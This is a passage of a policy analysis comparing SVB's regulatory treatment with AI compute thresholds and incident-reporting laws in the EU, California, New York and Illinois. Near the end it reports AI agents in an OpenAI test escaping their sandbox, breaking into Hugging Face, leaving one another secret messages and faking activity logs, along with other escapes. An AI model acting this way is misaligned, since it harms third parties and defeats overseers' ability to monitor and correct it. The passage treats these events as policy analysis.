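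But SVB's managers had a poor record with such exercises. The bank had breached its own limits on long-term interest rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it brought the measure back within the limit by changing its assumptions about how long depositors would stay, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of the review. It also removed hedges that would have paid out when rates rose. Had a test been compulsory, the same managers might have chosen another convenient assumption, unless examiners challenged it.

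### Liquidity

SVB would not have met the full liquidity coverage ratio requirement. Using the bank's monthly reports, the Federal Reserve estimated that its ratio was below the required 100% at the end of every month from March 2022 to February 2023, with a low of 73% in September. SVB's shortfall in easily sold assets was roughly $8 billion in December 2022, when the ratio was about 91%, and roughly $14 billion in February 2023, when it was about 83%. Banks usually keep a margin above the minimum, so SVB would probably have needed to add more than these amounts.

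This is the strongest evidence against the 2019 changes, but it has little to do with the asset threshold. SVB never reached $250 billion in assets. Under the earlier rules, it would have had to meet the full ratio only because its foreign exposure passed $10 billion in the second quarter of 2020. Regulators replaced that criterion in 2019 with the much higher one for cross-border activity, which the 2018 law did not require.

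Bankregblog explains in *The Biden Administration's Fact Sheet on the Regulation of Large Regional Banks* that without the foreign exposure, SVB would have faced only the lighter version, effectively 70% of the full ratio. SVB would probably have passed it. The Federal Reserve calculated that the bank met the current 70% version in each of the twelve months, with a ratio of about 102% or 103%. A domestic bank with the same depositors and bonds could therefore have satisfied the old rules as well.

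Even the full ratio was designed for a slower run. A shortfall of $14 billion at a ratio of 83% implies projected net outflows of about $80 billion over 30 days. SVB's customers tried to withdraw $142 billion in two days. The missing $14 billion would have covered about a third of the first day's withdrawals.

The ratio might have been more useful earlier, because it would have required SVB to correct its shortfall during 2022, test whether it could turn its liquid assets into cash, and publish its ratio every quarter. SVB was poorly prepared to raise cash in March 2023. During 2022 it had not tested its ability to borrow from the Federal Reserve's emergency lending facility, and it lacked the right collateral arrangements. The Federal Reserve thought better arrangements would probably not have saved the bank but could have made its failure more orderly.

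A second standard, the net stable funding ratio, would have made SVB look safer than it was. The ratio compares a bank's assets with the funding it can expect to keep for a year, and SVB would have passed because the formula treated its funding as stable enough. The standard was only a proposal before 2019, so the Federal Reserve assumed for its comparison that regulators would have adopted it and applied it to the same banks as the full liquidity coverage ratio.

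The liquidity stress-testing requirement that did take effect for SVB, in July 2022, revealed the problem, because the bank repeatedly failed its own internal test. Managers were slow to arrange more sources of funding, and they switched the test to less conservative assumptions. Examiners accepted a description of the shortfall as "operational", although the shortfall broke the regulation and should have led to an order for immediate action. Under the earlier rules, SVB would have started testing sooner and run the test monthly instead of quarterly. That would have produced more failed tests, and perhaps an earlier argument about them.

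### Unrealised losses

The earlier rules would also have made SVB count its unrealised losses on bonds classed as available for sale. SVB had paid $28.6 billion for the bonds of this type it held at the end of 2022, and could have sold them then for $26.1 billion. After tax and other adjustments, the loss would have reduced its main measure of capital from $13.7 billion to $11.8 billion. The Federal Reserve calculated that this capital would have fallen from 12.1% to 10.4% of risk-weighted assets.

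The bank would still have been well above the 7% it needed to avoid limits on dividends and bonuses. A fall of 1.7 percentage points might have worried investors or persuaded the board to raise capital in 2022, when that would have been easier, but it would not have shown that the bank was close to failure. As with the full liquidity coverage ratio, SVB would have had to count these losses because of its foreign exposure, not its total assets.

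Most of SVB's unrealised losses were on bonds it had classed as held to maturity, which grew from $15 billion in 2018 to $98 billion in 2021. Price falls on these bonds did not count against capital either before or after 2019. Federal Reserve staff calculated that all of SVB's unrealised losses equalled 110% of its capital in the third quarter of 2022. Under the pre-2019 treatment of available-for-sale bonds, its capital would have been about 14% lower at the end of 2022. Under both sets of rules, a bank whose unrealised losses exceeded its capital could report that it was well capitalised, as long as it never had to sell the bonds.

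### What supervisors already knew

Under the earlier rules, supervisors would have had FR Y-14 data three years sooner. The old threshold for the FR 2052a was also lower, so they would have seen its monthly figures well before January 2022. Monthly data from 2019 and 2020 would have shown large deposits arriving from a few industries and the bank investing them in long-term bonds.

Examiners had noticed both without the extra reports. According to the Federal Reserve OIG, they wrote in March 2019 that SVB's funding was concentrated in private equity and venture capital firms and could become volatile on short notice. They told the bank to improve its liquidity management, but then gave it the top rating for liquidity, 1 on a scale of 1 to 5, because it had plenty of cash. The bank kept that rating in 2020 and again in May 2021.

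Once SVB was in the large-bank group, the warnings became more specific. According to the Federal Reserve's list of open issues, examiners opened six findings on liquidity in November 2021, covering the design of the bank's stress tests, its emergency funding plan and how it grouped deposits by likelihood of withdrawal. In June 2022 a monitoring team in Washington put SVB on a list of the banks with the highest unrealised losses relative to capital. None of the banks ranked above it was larger, according to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, another chapter of the review. The team cautioned that such banks might have to sell bonds at a loss if depositors withdrew their money, as SVB did nine months later.

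On 14 February 2023, staff briefed the Federal Reserve's governors on rising interest rates and used SVB as an example of a large bank at risk, but did not ask for a decision. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers.

A threshold can also reduce how closely officials read the data they have, and the 2018 changes did harm in this way. The Federal Reserve divides its examiners into groups by the size of the banks they supervise. In July 2018 it raised the regional group's upper limit from $50 billion to $100 billion in assets to match the new law. The change kept SVB out of the large-bank group for at least three more years. Officials told the Federal Reserve OIG that the regional group treated a bank with $10 billion in assets the same way as one with $95 billion.

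Examiners planned their work on SVB using a model designed for community banks, which have less than $10 billion in assets. The recommended time for reviewing SVB's liquidity was 50 hours in both 2019 and 2020. Examiners spent 7,919 hours on the whole bank in 2019 and 6,872 in 2020, more than recommended but fewer than in earlier years, when SVB was smaller. The large-bank team spent 24,719 hours in 2022.

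The pandemic made this worse because the Federal Reserve ranked its examinations by priority in 2020, and the top two of its five tiers contained no work on regional banks. It judged SVB low risk because technology companies were doing better than hotels and restaurants, and examiners cancelled five planned examinations. If a large-bank team had supervised SVB, that team would also have faced the pandemic, but SVB would not have started in such a low-priority group.

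The bank kept its old ratings when it moved to the large-bank supervision team. That team found serious weaknesses in autumn 2021 but hesitated to downgrade a bank that colleagues had approved a few months earlier. Officials postponed the new ratings by six months to collect more evidence, and the first downgrade came in August 2022. The team was not fully staffed until that month.

Size still affected SVB's treatment inside the large-bank group. In 2022 the Federal Reserve discussed how unrealised losses affected capital at the banks in one of its joint examinations, but SVB was too small to be included. In September 2022 officials heard that SVB received fewer examiners because it was in the lowest of the groups used to allocate them. By then SVB had more than $200 billion in assets, and the monitoring team had already put it on a watch list.

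### How the official reviews divide the blame

Barr's review gives four causes of the bank's failure. The board and managers failed to manage its risks, supervisors did not grasp how vulnerable it was, they did not make it fix the problems they found, and the Federal Reserve's approach to tailoring weakened both the rules and how supervisors applied them. The claim about the rules is stronger than the claim about supervisors, because the weaker rules are a matter of record. Even so, the review says higher requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" (quoted in regreport.info's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB*, 2023), though they would probably have made the bank more resilient.

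The other claim is that pressure from their superiors made supervisors timid. Staff told the Federal Reserve's reviewers that under the previous vice chair for supervision, Randal Quarles, they felt they had to reduce the burden on banks and gather more evidence before acting, although no written policy required this. In 2021, for example, staff dropped a planned enforcement agreement over SVB's computer systems because they believed policymakers would not support it. The interviews are reasonable evidence of how staff felt, but staff had reason to prefer an explanation that put some of the blame on their superiors.

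The inspector general's September 2023 report puts more weight on supervisors. It found that examiners did not adapt as SVB grew, that the Federal Reserve handled the bank's move to the large-bank group badly, and that examiners should have looked much harder at rising interest rates. The 2018 law and the tailoring rule are together one of four reasons the report gives for the first finding. The others are too few examiner hours, too little experience with large banks, and the pandemic.

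Davis Polk, a law firm that represents banks, reads the report as finding no fault with tailoring except during what the firm calls the short period when SVB had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets. The firm concludes that stricter rules for all banks above $100 billion would be a serious mistake. It also notes that the inspector general does not repeat the charge against Quarles. Quarles says he urged examiners in meetings to focus on interest rates and liquidity, but the public cannot check this without a transcript.

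That reading is a mostly fair description of what the inspector general wrote about examination intensity. But SVB took about three years to grow from $50 billion to $100 billion in assets and stayed with the regional examiners for another six months, and those periods together make up most of the five years before its failure. The second finding also bears on the tailoring rule, because the Federal Reserve OIG attributed the poor handover partly to officials' wish not to appear to apply the enhanced standards early. SVB already had more than $100 billion in assets at that point.

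The inspector general also had a narrower task, which by law was to explain the loss to the deposit insurance fund and review the Federal Reserve's supervision of the bank. Unlike Barr's team, the office did not recalculate SVB's liquidity or capital under the earlier rules, so its silence about those rules is weak evidence that they would have made no difference.

Federal Reserve officials reopened the question in 2026. Michelle Bowman, who now holds Barr's former post, hired the consulting firm Starling to conduct an outside review. Bowman (2026) announced its first results on 18 September in *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*. Starling blamed a "culture of risk aversion" and scattered decision-making among supervisors, and rejected deregulation as a cause, according to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*. Consistent with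 the warning of June 2022, Bowman has since said that supervisors knew of the bank's major vulnerabilities at least nine months before it failed, as reported in EconoTimes' *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says* (2026).

The finding about supervisors is well supported, but so far the finding about deregulation is not. Starling's preliminary work assesses the conclusions of three earlier government reviews, according to *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026). According to McMurray's *Did "inadequate talent" lead to the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank?*, Starling's interim report draws on interviews with 16 employees of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which supervised SVB. Such interviews can show why examiners hesitated, but not how a bank would have behaved under a liquidity requirement it never had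 to meet. The review was also more likely to find shortcomings in supervision than faults in the rules, because identifying those shortcomings is its stated purpose on the Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* page.

Senators have also questioned the review's independence. In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in February, they told Bowman that several government reviews had already identified the deregulation as a key contributor. In a second letter, published in June, they wrote that Starling appeared to have close ties to Quarles, the architect of the 2019 rule, and that Bowman had voted for it. The possible conflict of interest is a reason to give more weight to the figures, which anyone can check against the bank's reports, but it does not show that the findings are wrong.

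### What the thresholds explain

If Congress and the Federal Reserve had left the main threshold at $50 billion and changed nothing else, a large-bank team would have taken over SVB's supervision around 2019. The bank was then about a third of its eventual size, and its bond portfolio was still small. The team would have had detailed data, a capital plan, far more than 50 hours to review liquidity, and two or three years to press for changes before interest rates rose. Supervisors lost that time because the higher threshold was plainly under-inclusive.

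The threshold explains much less of what happened after mid-2021, when SVB was already above it and examiners were finding the right problems but responding slowly. Part of the remaining delay came from the phase-in, which could have been shorter at any threshold. A $50 billion threshold would not have changed the treatment of bonds held to maturity, the choice of stress scenarios or the assumption that withdrawals would take weeks, because those were separate decisions.

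Signature Bank and First Republic, which also failed that spring, each had more than $100 billion in assets, but shareholders owned them directly rather than through a holding company. The Federal Reserve's categories apply to holding companies, so neither bank was in a category, and the Federal Reserve would not have tested either bank at any asset threshold.

The old threshold would not have closed this gap, because the enhanced standards had depended on the same legal form since 2010. The 2018 law affected the two banks only in that it ended the requirement that they run their own stress tests, which had applied to banks as well as their parent companies. Outside audits failed too. KPMG approved the accounts of SVB, Signature and First Republic shortly before all three collapsed, as the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *This Industry Is a Joke* (2025) reports.

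Regulators can avoid the gap by placing a duty on the bank itself. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation already does this by requiring large insured banks to plan for their own failure. SVB became subject to that requirement in 2021, when its average assets passed $100 billion, and submitted its plan on 1 December 2022, about three months before the run.

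## Which reporting duties do AI compute thresholds trigger?

An executive order by President Biden introduced compute thresholds into US policy in October 2023. Companies training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the federal government about the work, their protections against theft and their safety test results. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, like banking groups' returns. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had adopted the rule.

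A newer executive order sets up a voluntary scheme for "frontier models", the most advanced ones. It leaves the director of the National Security Agency to set the compute threshold, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois impose binding duties. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' frontier AI laws.

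| Law | Compute threshold | Company-size test | Main reports apart from incidents | Incident reports | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023) | 10^26; 10^23 for biological data | None | Training plans, security and test results, to the federal government | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25, cumulative | None | Notice to the European Commission within two weeks | To the AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate, "without undue delay" | Applies since August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
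| California SB 53 | 10^26, including later fine-tuning | Over $500 million in revenue for the heavier duties | Public transparency report; from large developers, also a safety framework and summaries of internal-use risk | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | As in California, plus a disclosure statement from large developers | To an office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
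| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | As in New York, plus an annual audit of large developers | To the emergency management agency and the attorney general within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |

All three state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The 24-hour report goes to the police or another suitable authority.

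### The EU AI Act

The EU also uses a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. Developers typically use about that much compute to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large dataset, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The provider of a general-purpose model, the company that puts it on the EU market under its own name, must publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. It must also keep technical documentation, but it only has to give this to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, if asked.

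The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is as capable as the most advanced ones and therefore carries "systemic risk". The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The model in the earlier example, trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations, would have crossed it a little over three weeks into a twelve-week training run. But the provider would have known this from its training plan, so the notice would have been due within two weeks of settling the plan.

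A provider can try to rebut the presumption by arguing in its notice that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones and so does not pose systemic risk. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. Otherwise, they apply from the moment the model met the threshold. Filing an objection therefore does not delay the duties, and a provider that stops work on its safety tests while it waits risks breaching them.

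The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Rebuttal and designation therefore allow corrections when the threshold covers too many models or too few. The three state laws provide for neither. They cover a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations but not one trained with 0.9 × 10^26, even if the second is more capable.

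Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks they pose across the EU. They must also protect the models and the hardware they run on from attack, and report serious incidents. These duties apply whatever the provider's revenue. The Act's exemptions for open-source models, whose weights anyone can download, do not cover models with systemic risk.

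These rules have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine providers for breaking them until a year later. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, so in December 2026 some older models above the threshold are still in this grace period.

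### Who is responsible for a modified model

Many companies take a finished model and train it further. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 count such a company as the provider of a new model only if the further training uses more than a third of the original model's compute. For an original trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations, the limit is 1.2 × 10^25, so a company could use 10^25 operations to modify the model without counting as the provider of a new one.

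If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of a fixed number. That number is 10^25 for models with systemic risk and 10^23 for other general-purpose models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and new training data.

The one-third rule does not apply to the company that made the original model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that that company's later training belongs to the same model's life cycle, however much compute it uses, so a developer cannot restart the compute count by renaming an update. The Commission's guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

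The state laws use a fixed number for modifiers too. They count compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. But in California and New York, a "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to pass 10^26.

Suppose a start-up uses 5 × 10^25 operations to modify an open-source model that another company trained with 1.2 × 10^26. That is more than one third of the original compute (one third is 4 × 10^25), so the start-up is a provider in the EU. The finished model's total is 1.7 × 10^26 operations, well above the state threshold of 10^26, but the start-up's own share is only half of what California requires. Illinois dropped the words about what the person "has used, or intends to use" from its definition, which leaves slightly more room to argue that the start-up is covered there.

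### California's two tiers

California's legislature passed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a working group (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). SB 1047 would have placed duties on developers, auditors and companies that rent out computing power, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. SB 53 covers only developers and mostly requires them to publish and report information. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the purpose of SB 53 as producing evidence about AI risks that lawmakers can use later. The law lets companies design their own safety practices and gives officials some ways to check their claims.

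The law has applied since 1 January 2026, and some provisions take effect a year later, according to the National Law Review. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), any developer above the compute threshold must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives basic facts such as the model's release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on those uses. The developer must also report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It may not retaliate against employees who handle safety incidents if they warn the authorities about a serious danger.

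The heavier duties fall on a "large frontier developer", meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same owner. A small AI laboratory owned by a big retailer therefore counts as large, but an independent laboratory in which the retailer holds a minority stake usually does not.

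Using the previous year's revenue causes a delay, much as the four-quarter average does for banks. A start-up that earns $100 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 does not count as large until 1 January 2028. AI companies can grow much faster than banks, so a year's delay may matter more for them than it did for SVB.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The framework describes how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it uses, how it protects model weights and how it responds to incidents. The developer must also include summaries of its risk assessments in each transparency report and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

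A company does not need a transparency report for models it uses only internally, because that duty begins when outsiders get access. But a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. It must do this every three months unless it chooses another reasonable schedule. This is the closest equivalent in AI law to a bank's quarterly return, but a banking group fills in the same standard tables as its peers, so examiners can compare them, while an AI developer summarises whatever assessments it has made in its own terms.

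Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the law sets no fine for them if they fail to do so.

### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment rewriting it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes most of its definitions almost word for word from California's law, including the compute threshold and the revenue test. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts accredited universities in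 the state when they do academic research.

New York put its Department of Financial Services, which also supervises state-chartered banks, in charge of the law. From January 2027, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement names the company, its offices, its main owners and three people whom officials can contact. Large developers also share the cost of running the new office, and one that fails to file can owe $1,000 a day.

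The office can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, which gives it more freedom than California's Office of Emergency Services. A developer needs the office's agreement to send its internal-use summaries less often than quarterly. CSIS notes that the RAISE Act lacks the whistleblower protections common in similar frameworks.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* combines California's employee protections with a disclosure statement like New York's, renewed every year rather than every two years. These duties start in January 2027. Large developers have until January 2028 to publish a framework and begin audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety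 Law* (2026).

The main addition is an annual audit. A large developer must hire an independent firm to check whether it has substantially complied with the law's transparency and framework requirements, and neither company may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then publishes a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

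Under this law, an auditor can find that a developer followed its framework even if the framework was weak. The audit is still useful because without it, officials would mostly have to take a company's word that it ran the tests it promised.

New York and Illinois allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. As in California, the penalties apply only to large developers. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, a $3 million fine is 0.03% of that revenue, so the public filings and the risk of embarrassment probably matter more than the fine.

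Lawmakers estimate that the three states account for roughly 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine regards their laws as a national standard in practice, since developers will offer their advanced models in these states as well as elsewhere. Each law also allows officials to accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule. New York would still require copies of the reports, and Illinois would accept only a federal regime that includes independent audits.

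### Two gates before an incident report

A developer has to report an incident only if it involves a model above the compute threshold and fits the law's definition of a reportable incident. A company with a model above the threshold therefore doesn't have to report every serious thing the model does, though people often assume it must.

All three state laws define a "critical safety incident" in the same way. It is any of these events:

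- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

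The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

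Suppose a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations breaks into a hospital group's computers on its own and destroys records worth $200 million. The model is clearly covered. But the damage is a fifth of the $1 billion figure and no one was killed or injured, so on the natural reading of the definition, the developer does not have to report the attack unless the model also deceived it. A lawyer could argue that the attack was a catastrophic risk that happened to cause less harm than it might have. The text does not rule out this reading, and a cautious developer might report on that basis.

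Theft of the weights is an even clearer case, because the first item on the list does not apply if criminals copy a covered model and no one is physically hurt, however dangerous the model may be in their hands. SB 53 has a wider definition that includes property loss from such a theft, but uses it only to determine which employees the whistleblower protections cover.

Lowering the compute threshold would not make either event reportable, just as a lower asset threshold would not have made SVB count its losses on bonds held to maturity.

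The EU's second condition for reporting is broader and does not require 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The AI Act counts a death, serious harm to a person's health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU rules protecting fundamental rights. The hospital attack would very probably qualify.

The Act does not specify how many days a provider has to submit the report. A code of practice, which providers can follow to demonstrate compliance, sets deadlines by type of incident: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including theft of the model's weights), ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm.

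An event can also be severe enough to report but involve a developer below the compute threshold. If a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations helps someone release a nerve agent that kills 60 people, its developer has no reporting duty in the three states, provided it has never trained a larger model. California and Illinois encourage frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models, but that request doesn't cover companies with no frontier model. Members of the public may file a report, though few would know which model the attacker used.

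The second gate began to matter in practice in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations that include expanding incident reporting. These recommendations are not yet law, so the definition above still applies.

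### When the clock starts

The deadlines for reporting the same incident differ in both length and starting point. California gives developers 15 days from "discovering" the incident. Illinois gives them 72 hours from learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. New York also gives them 72 hours, starting either from that point or from determining that an incident has occurred.

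Suppose that at noon on 1 March 2027 engineers find evidence in their logs that a covered model has caused a fatal accident after escaping their control, and they confirm it on 10 March. If the logs are enough for a reasonable belief, the Illinois report is due by noon on 4 March. In California, a developer that treats confirmation as discovery could wait until 25 March. New York's wording might also let a developer count from 10 March, because it joins two starting points with "or" without saying that the earlier one controls. Illinois avoids this ambiguity by including only one starting point.

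Most of what developers file is confidential, because all three states exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from public records requests. Officials will instead publish anonymised summaries each year, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Investors and researchers can read much of a large bank's quarterly return and look for problems that examiners missed, but they will have to rely on the agencies to notice problems with AI incidents.

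### Two companies compared

Suppose two companies each release their only AI model in January 2027, in the EU and all three states. Company A has $2 billion in revenue and used 3 × 10^25 operations to train its model. Company B has $50 million in revenue and used 2 × 10^26.

Both models are above the EU's threshold of 10^25, so both companies must notify the Commission, test their models, reduce systemic risks, secure the weights and report serious incidents. Company A has a better chance of rebutting the presumption, because its model is only three times over the threshold and may be well behind the most advanced ones. The maximum fine is about $60 million for Company A (3% of its turnover) and €15 million for Company B (roughly a third of its annual revenue).

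Company A has no duties under the California, New York and Illinois laws. Its revenue is four times the $500 million threshold, but the revenue test applies only to companies that have crossed the compute threshold. If it later uses more than 7 × 10^25 further operations on the same model, the total will pass 10^26 and the company will become a large frontier developer at once. It would then have to provide a framework in California and New York, summaries of internal-use risk, and disclosure statements in New York and Illinois.

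Company B is a frontier developer in all three states, but not a large one. It must publish the short transparency report, report critical safety incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. In California and Illinois it must also follow the whistleblower rules. It does not need a framework, a disclosure statement or an audit, and no state can impose the civil penalties in these laws if it fails to report an incident. If it had kept the model for internal use, it would not have had to publish the transparency report.

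Neither company therefore has to publish a safety framework in any of the three states. Company A is exempt because of the decision to set the compute threshold at 10^26 operations. Company B's exemption is harder to defend. According to SB 53's findings, the aim is to spare "smaller companies behind the frontier", but a company that trains with 2 × 10^26 operations is small only in revenue. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million in hardware costs for 10^26 operations, Company B spent about $140 million on the training run, nearly three times its annual sales. With investors who can fund that, it can also afford to document how it tests the model.

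The revenue test is a proxy for whether a company can afford to comply. It works reasonably well for firms funded by sales, but less well for AI start-ups, which often run on investors' money for years. California's legislature anticipated part of the problem, writing in the same findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that it may then need to pass further laws.

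## Which powerful models and serious incidents fall below the AI thresholds?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers. California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in because it was not severe enough under the law, regardless of the compute behind the agents. In December, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. That is too little compute for SB 53 to cover those models, however capable they are.

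### The Hugging Face incident

During an internal OpenAI test of its models' hacking skills, AI agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported in September that about 700 agents took part in the attack.

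At a state legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He was evidently referring to the definition of a critical safety incident, because both news accounts use that definition to explain the outcome and neither mentions compute. The state's own review supports this reading. In November the Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* after consulting the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. The California governor's summary refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped tests, and its remedies include wider incident reporting.

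Under the definition, a theft of weights or a loss of control counts only if someone is killed or injured, and nobody was. No account reports harm near the 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage that define a catastrophic risk. The remaining category is deception of the developer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

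The law exempts deception in a test designed to provoke it, and both news accounts treat OpenAI's test as exempt. But OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, which may not be the same as provoking deception. Snow also spoke before METR published its findings in late August. The state could have argued that the deception clause applied, but it would also have had to show that the agents' behaviour revealed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

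The definition would still have excluded the hack if OpenAI had trained both models with 10^27 operations, ten times the threshold. Compute could matter in a later case, because a model partway through training may not have reached the threshold yet. For example, a run planned for 1.5 × 10^26 operations has used only 0.9 × 10^26 when it is 60% complete.

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Developers would have to watch for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. That would cover the Hugging Face hack, but probably not a separate incident in which an unreleased model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site. OpenAI disclosed that incident the day before it took responsibility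 for the hack.

In September 2025, before the law took effect, Winshell (2025) pointed out in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that developers would not have to report hacking that caused no harm.

A reporting duty would not have made the Hugging Face breach public much sooner, since Hugging Face announced it on 16 July and OpenAI took responsibility within days. The case for a reporting duty is stronger for less visible incidents. OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May, but the public learned of it only in September, from Reuters. Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own incidents after OpenAI did, and Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover those either.

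A company that discloses voluntarily can also limit what outside researchers examine. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another research group, examine the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers agreed not to look into how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had investigated and fixed the problem.

### Frontier models below 10^26 operations

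Anthropic's disclosure came in the article in which Kaplan discussed pre-training loss. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a note on the forum LessWrong, the article adds that in many cases the models used considerably less than 10^26 operations. The note also relays a clarification from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that the figures include post-training and reinforcement learning. So the models' position below the threshold does not result from Anthropic leaving out a stage that the law counts.

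Neither Kaplan nor McCandlish gives figures for individual models, and the exceptions to "most" may well be the strongest ones. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of training compute, guesses that Anthropic's top models, Mythos and Fable, are above 10^26 operations, that Opus 5.5 probably is too, and that several versions of Opus 4 are below. But these guesses can be far off. Nesov had earlier put Opus 4 at about 3 × 10^26 operations and, after the disclosure, considered a figure a quarter as large, which would move the model from above California's threshold to below it. Kaplan says public estimates have typically been too high.

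If one Claude model is above the threshold, Anthropic is still a large frontier developer and must publish a safety framework. But for a Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, California's SB 53 does not require Anthropic to publish a transparency report at release or to report incidents. Anthropic can still publish safety reports on such models voluntarily, but it could stop without violating SB 53. The EU would presume that the same model carries systemic risk, because the EU's threshold is ten times lower.

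California would need to address both the definition of an incident and the compute threshold. If it rewrote only the definition to cover the Hugging Face hack, an identical hack by most of the Claude models released in 2026 would still not be reportable.

### Better algorithms

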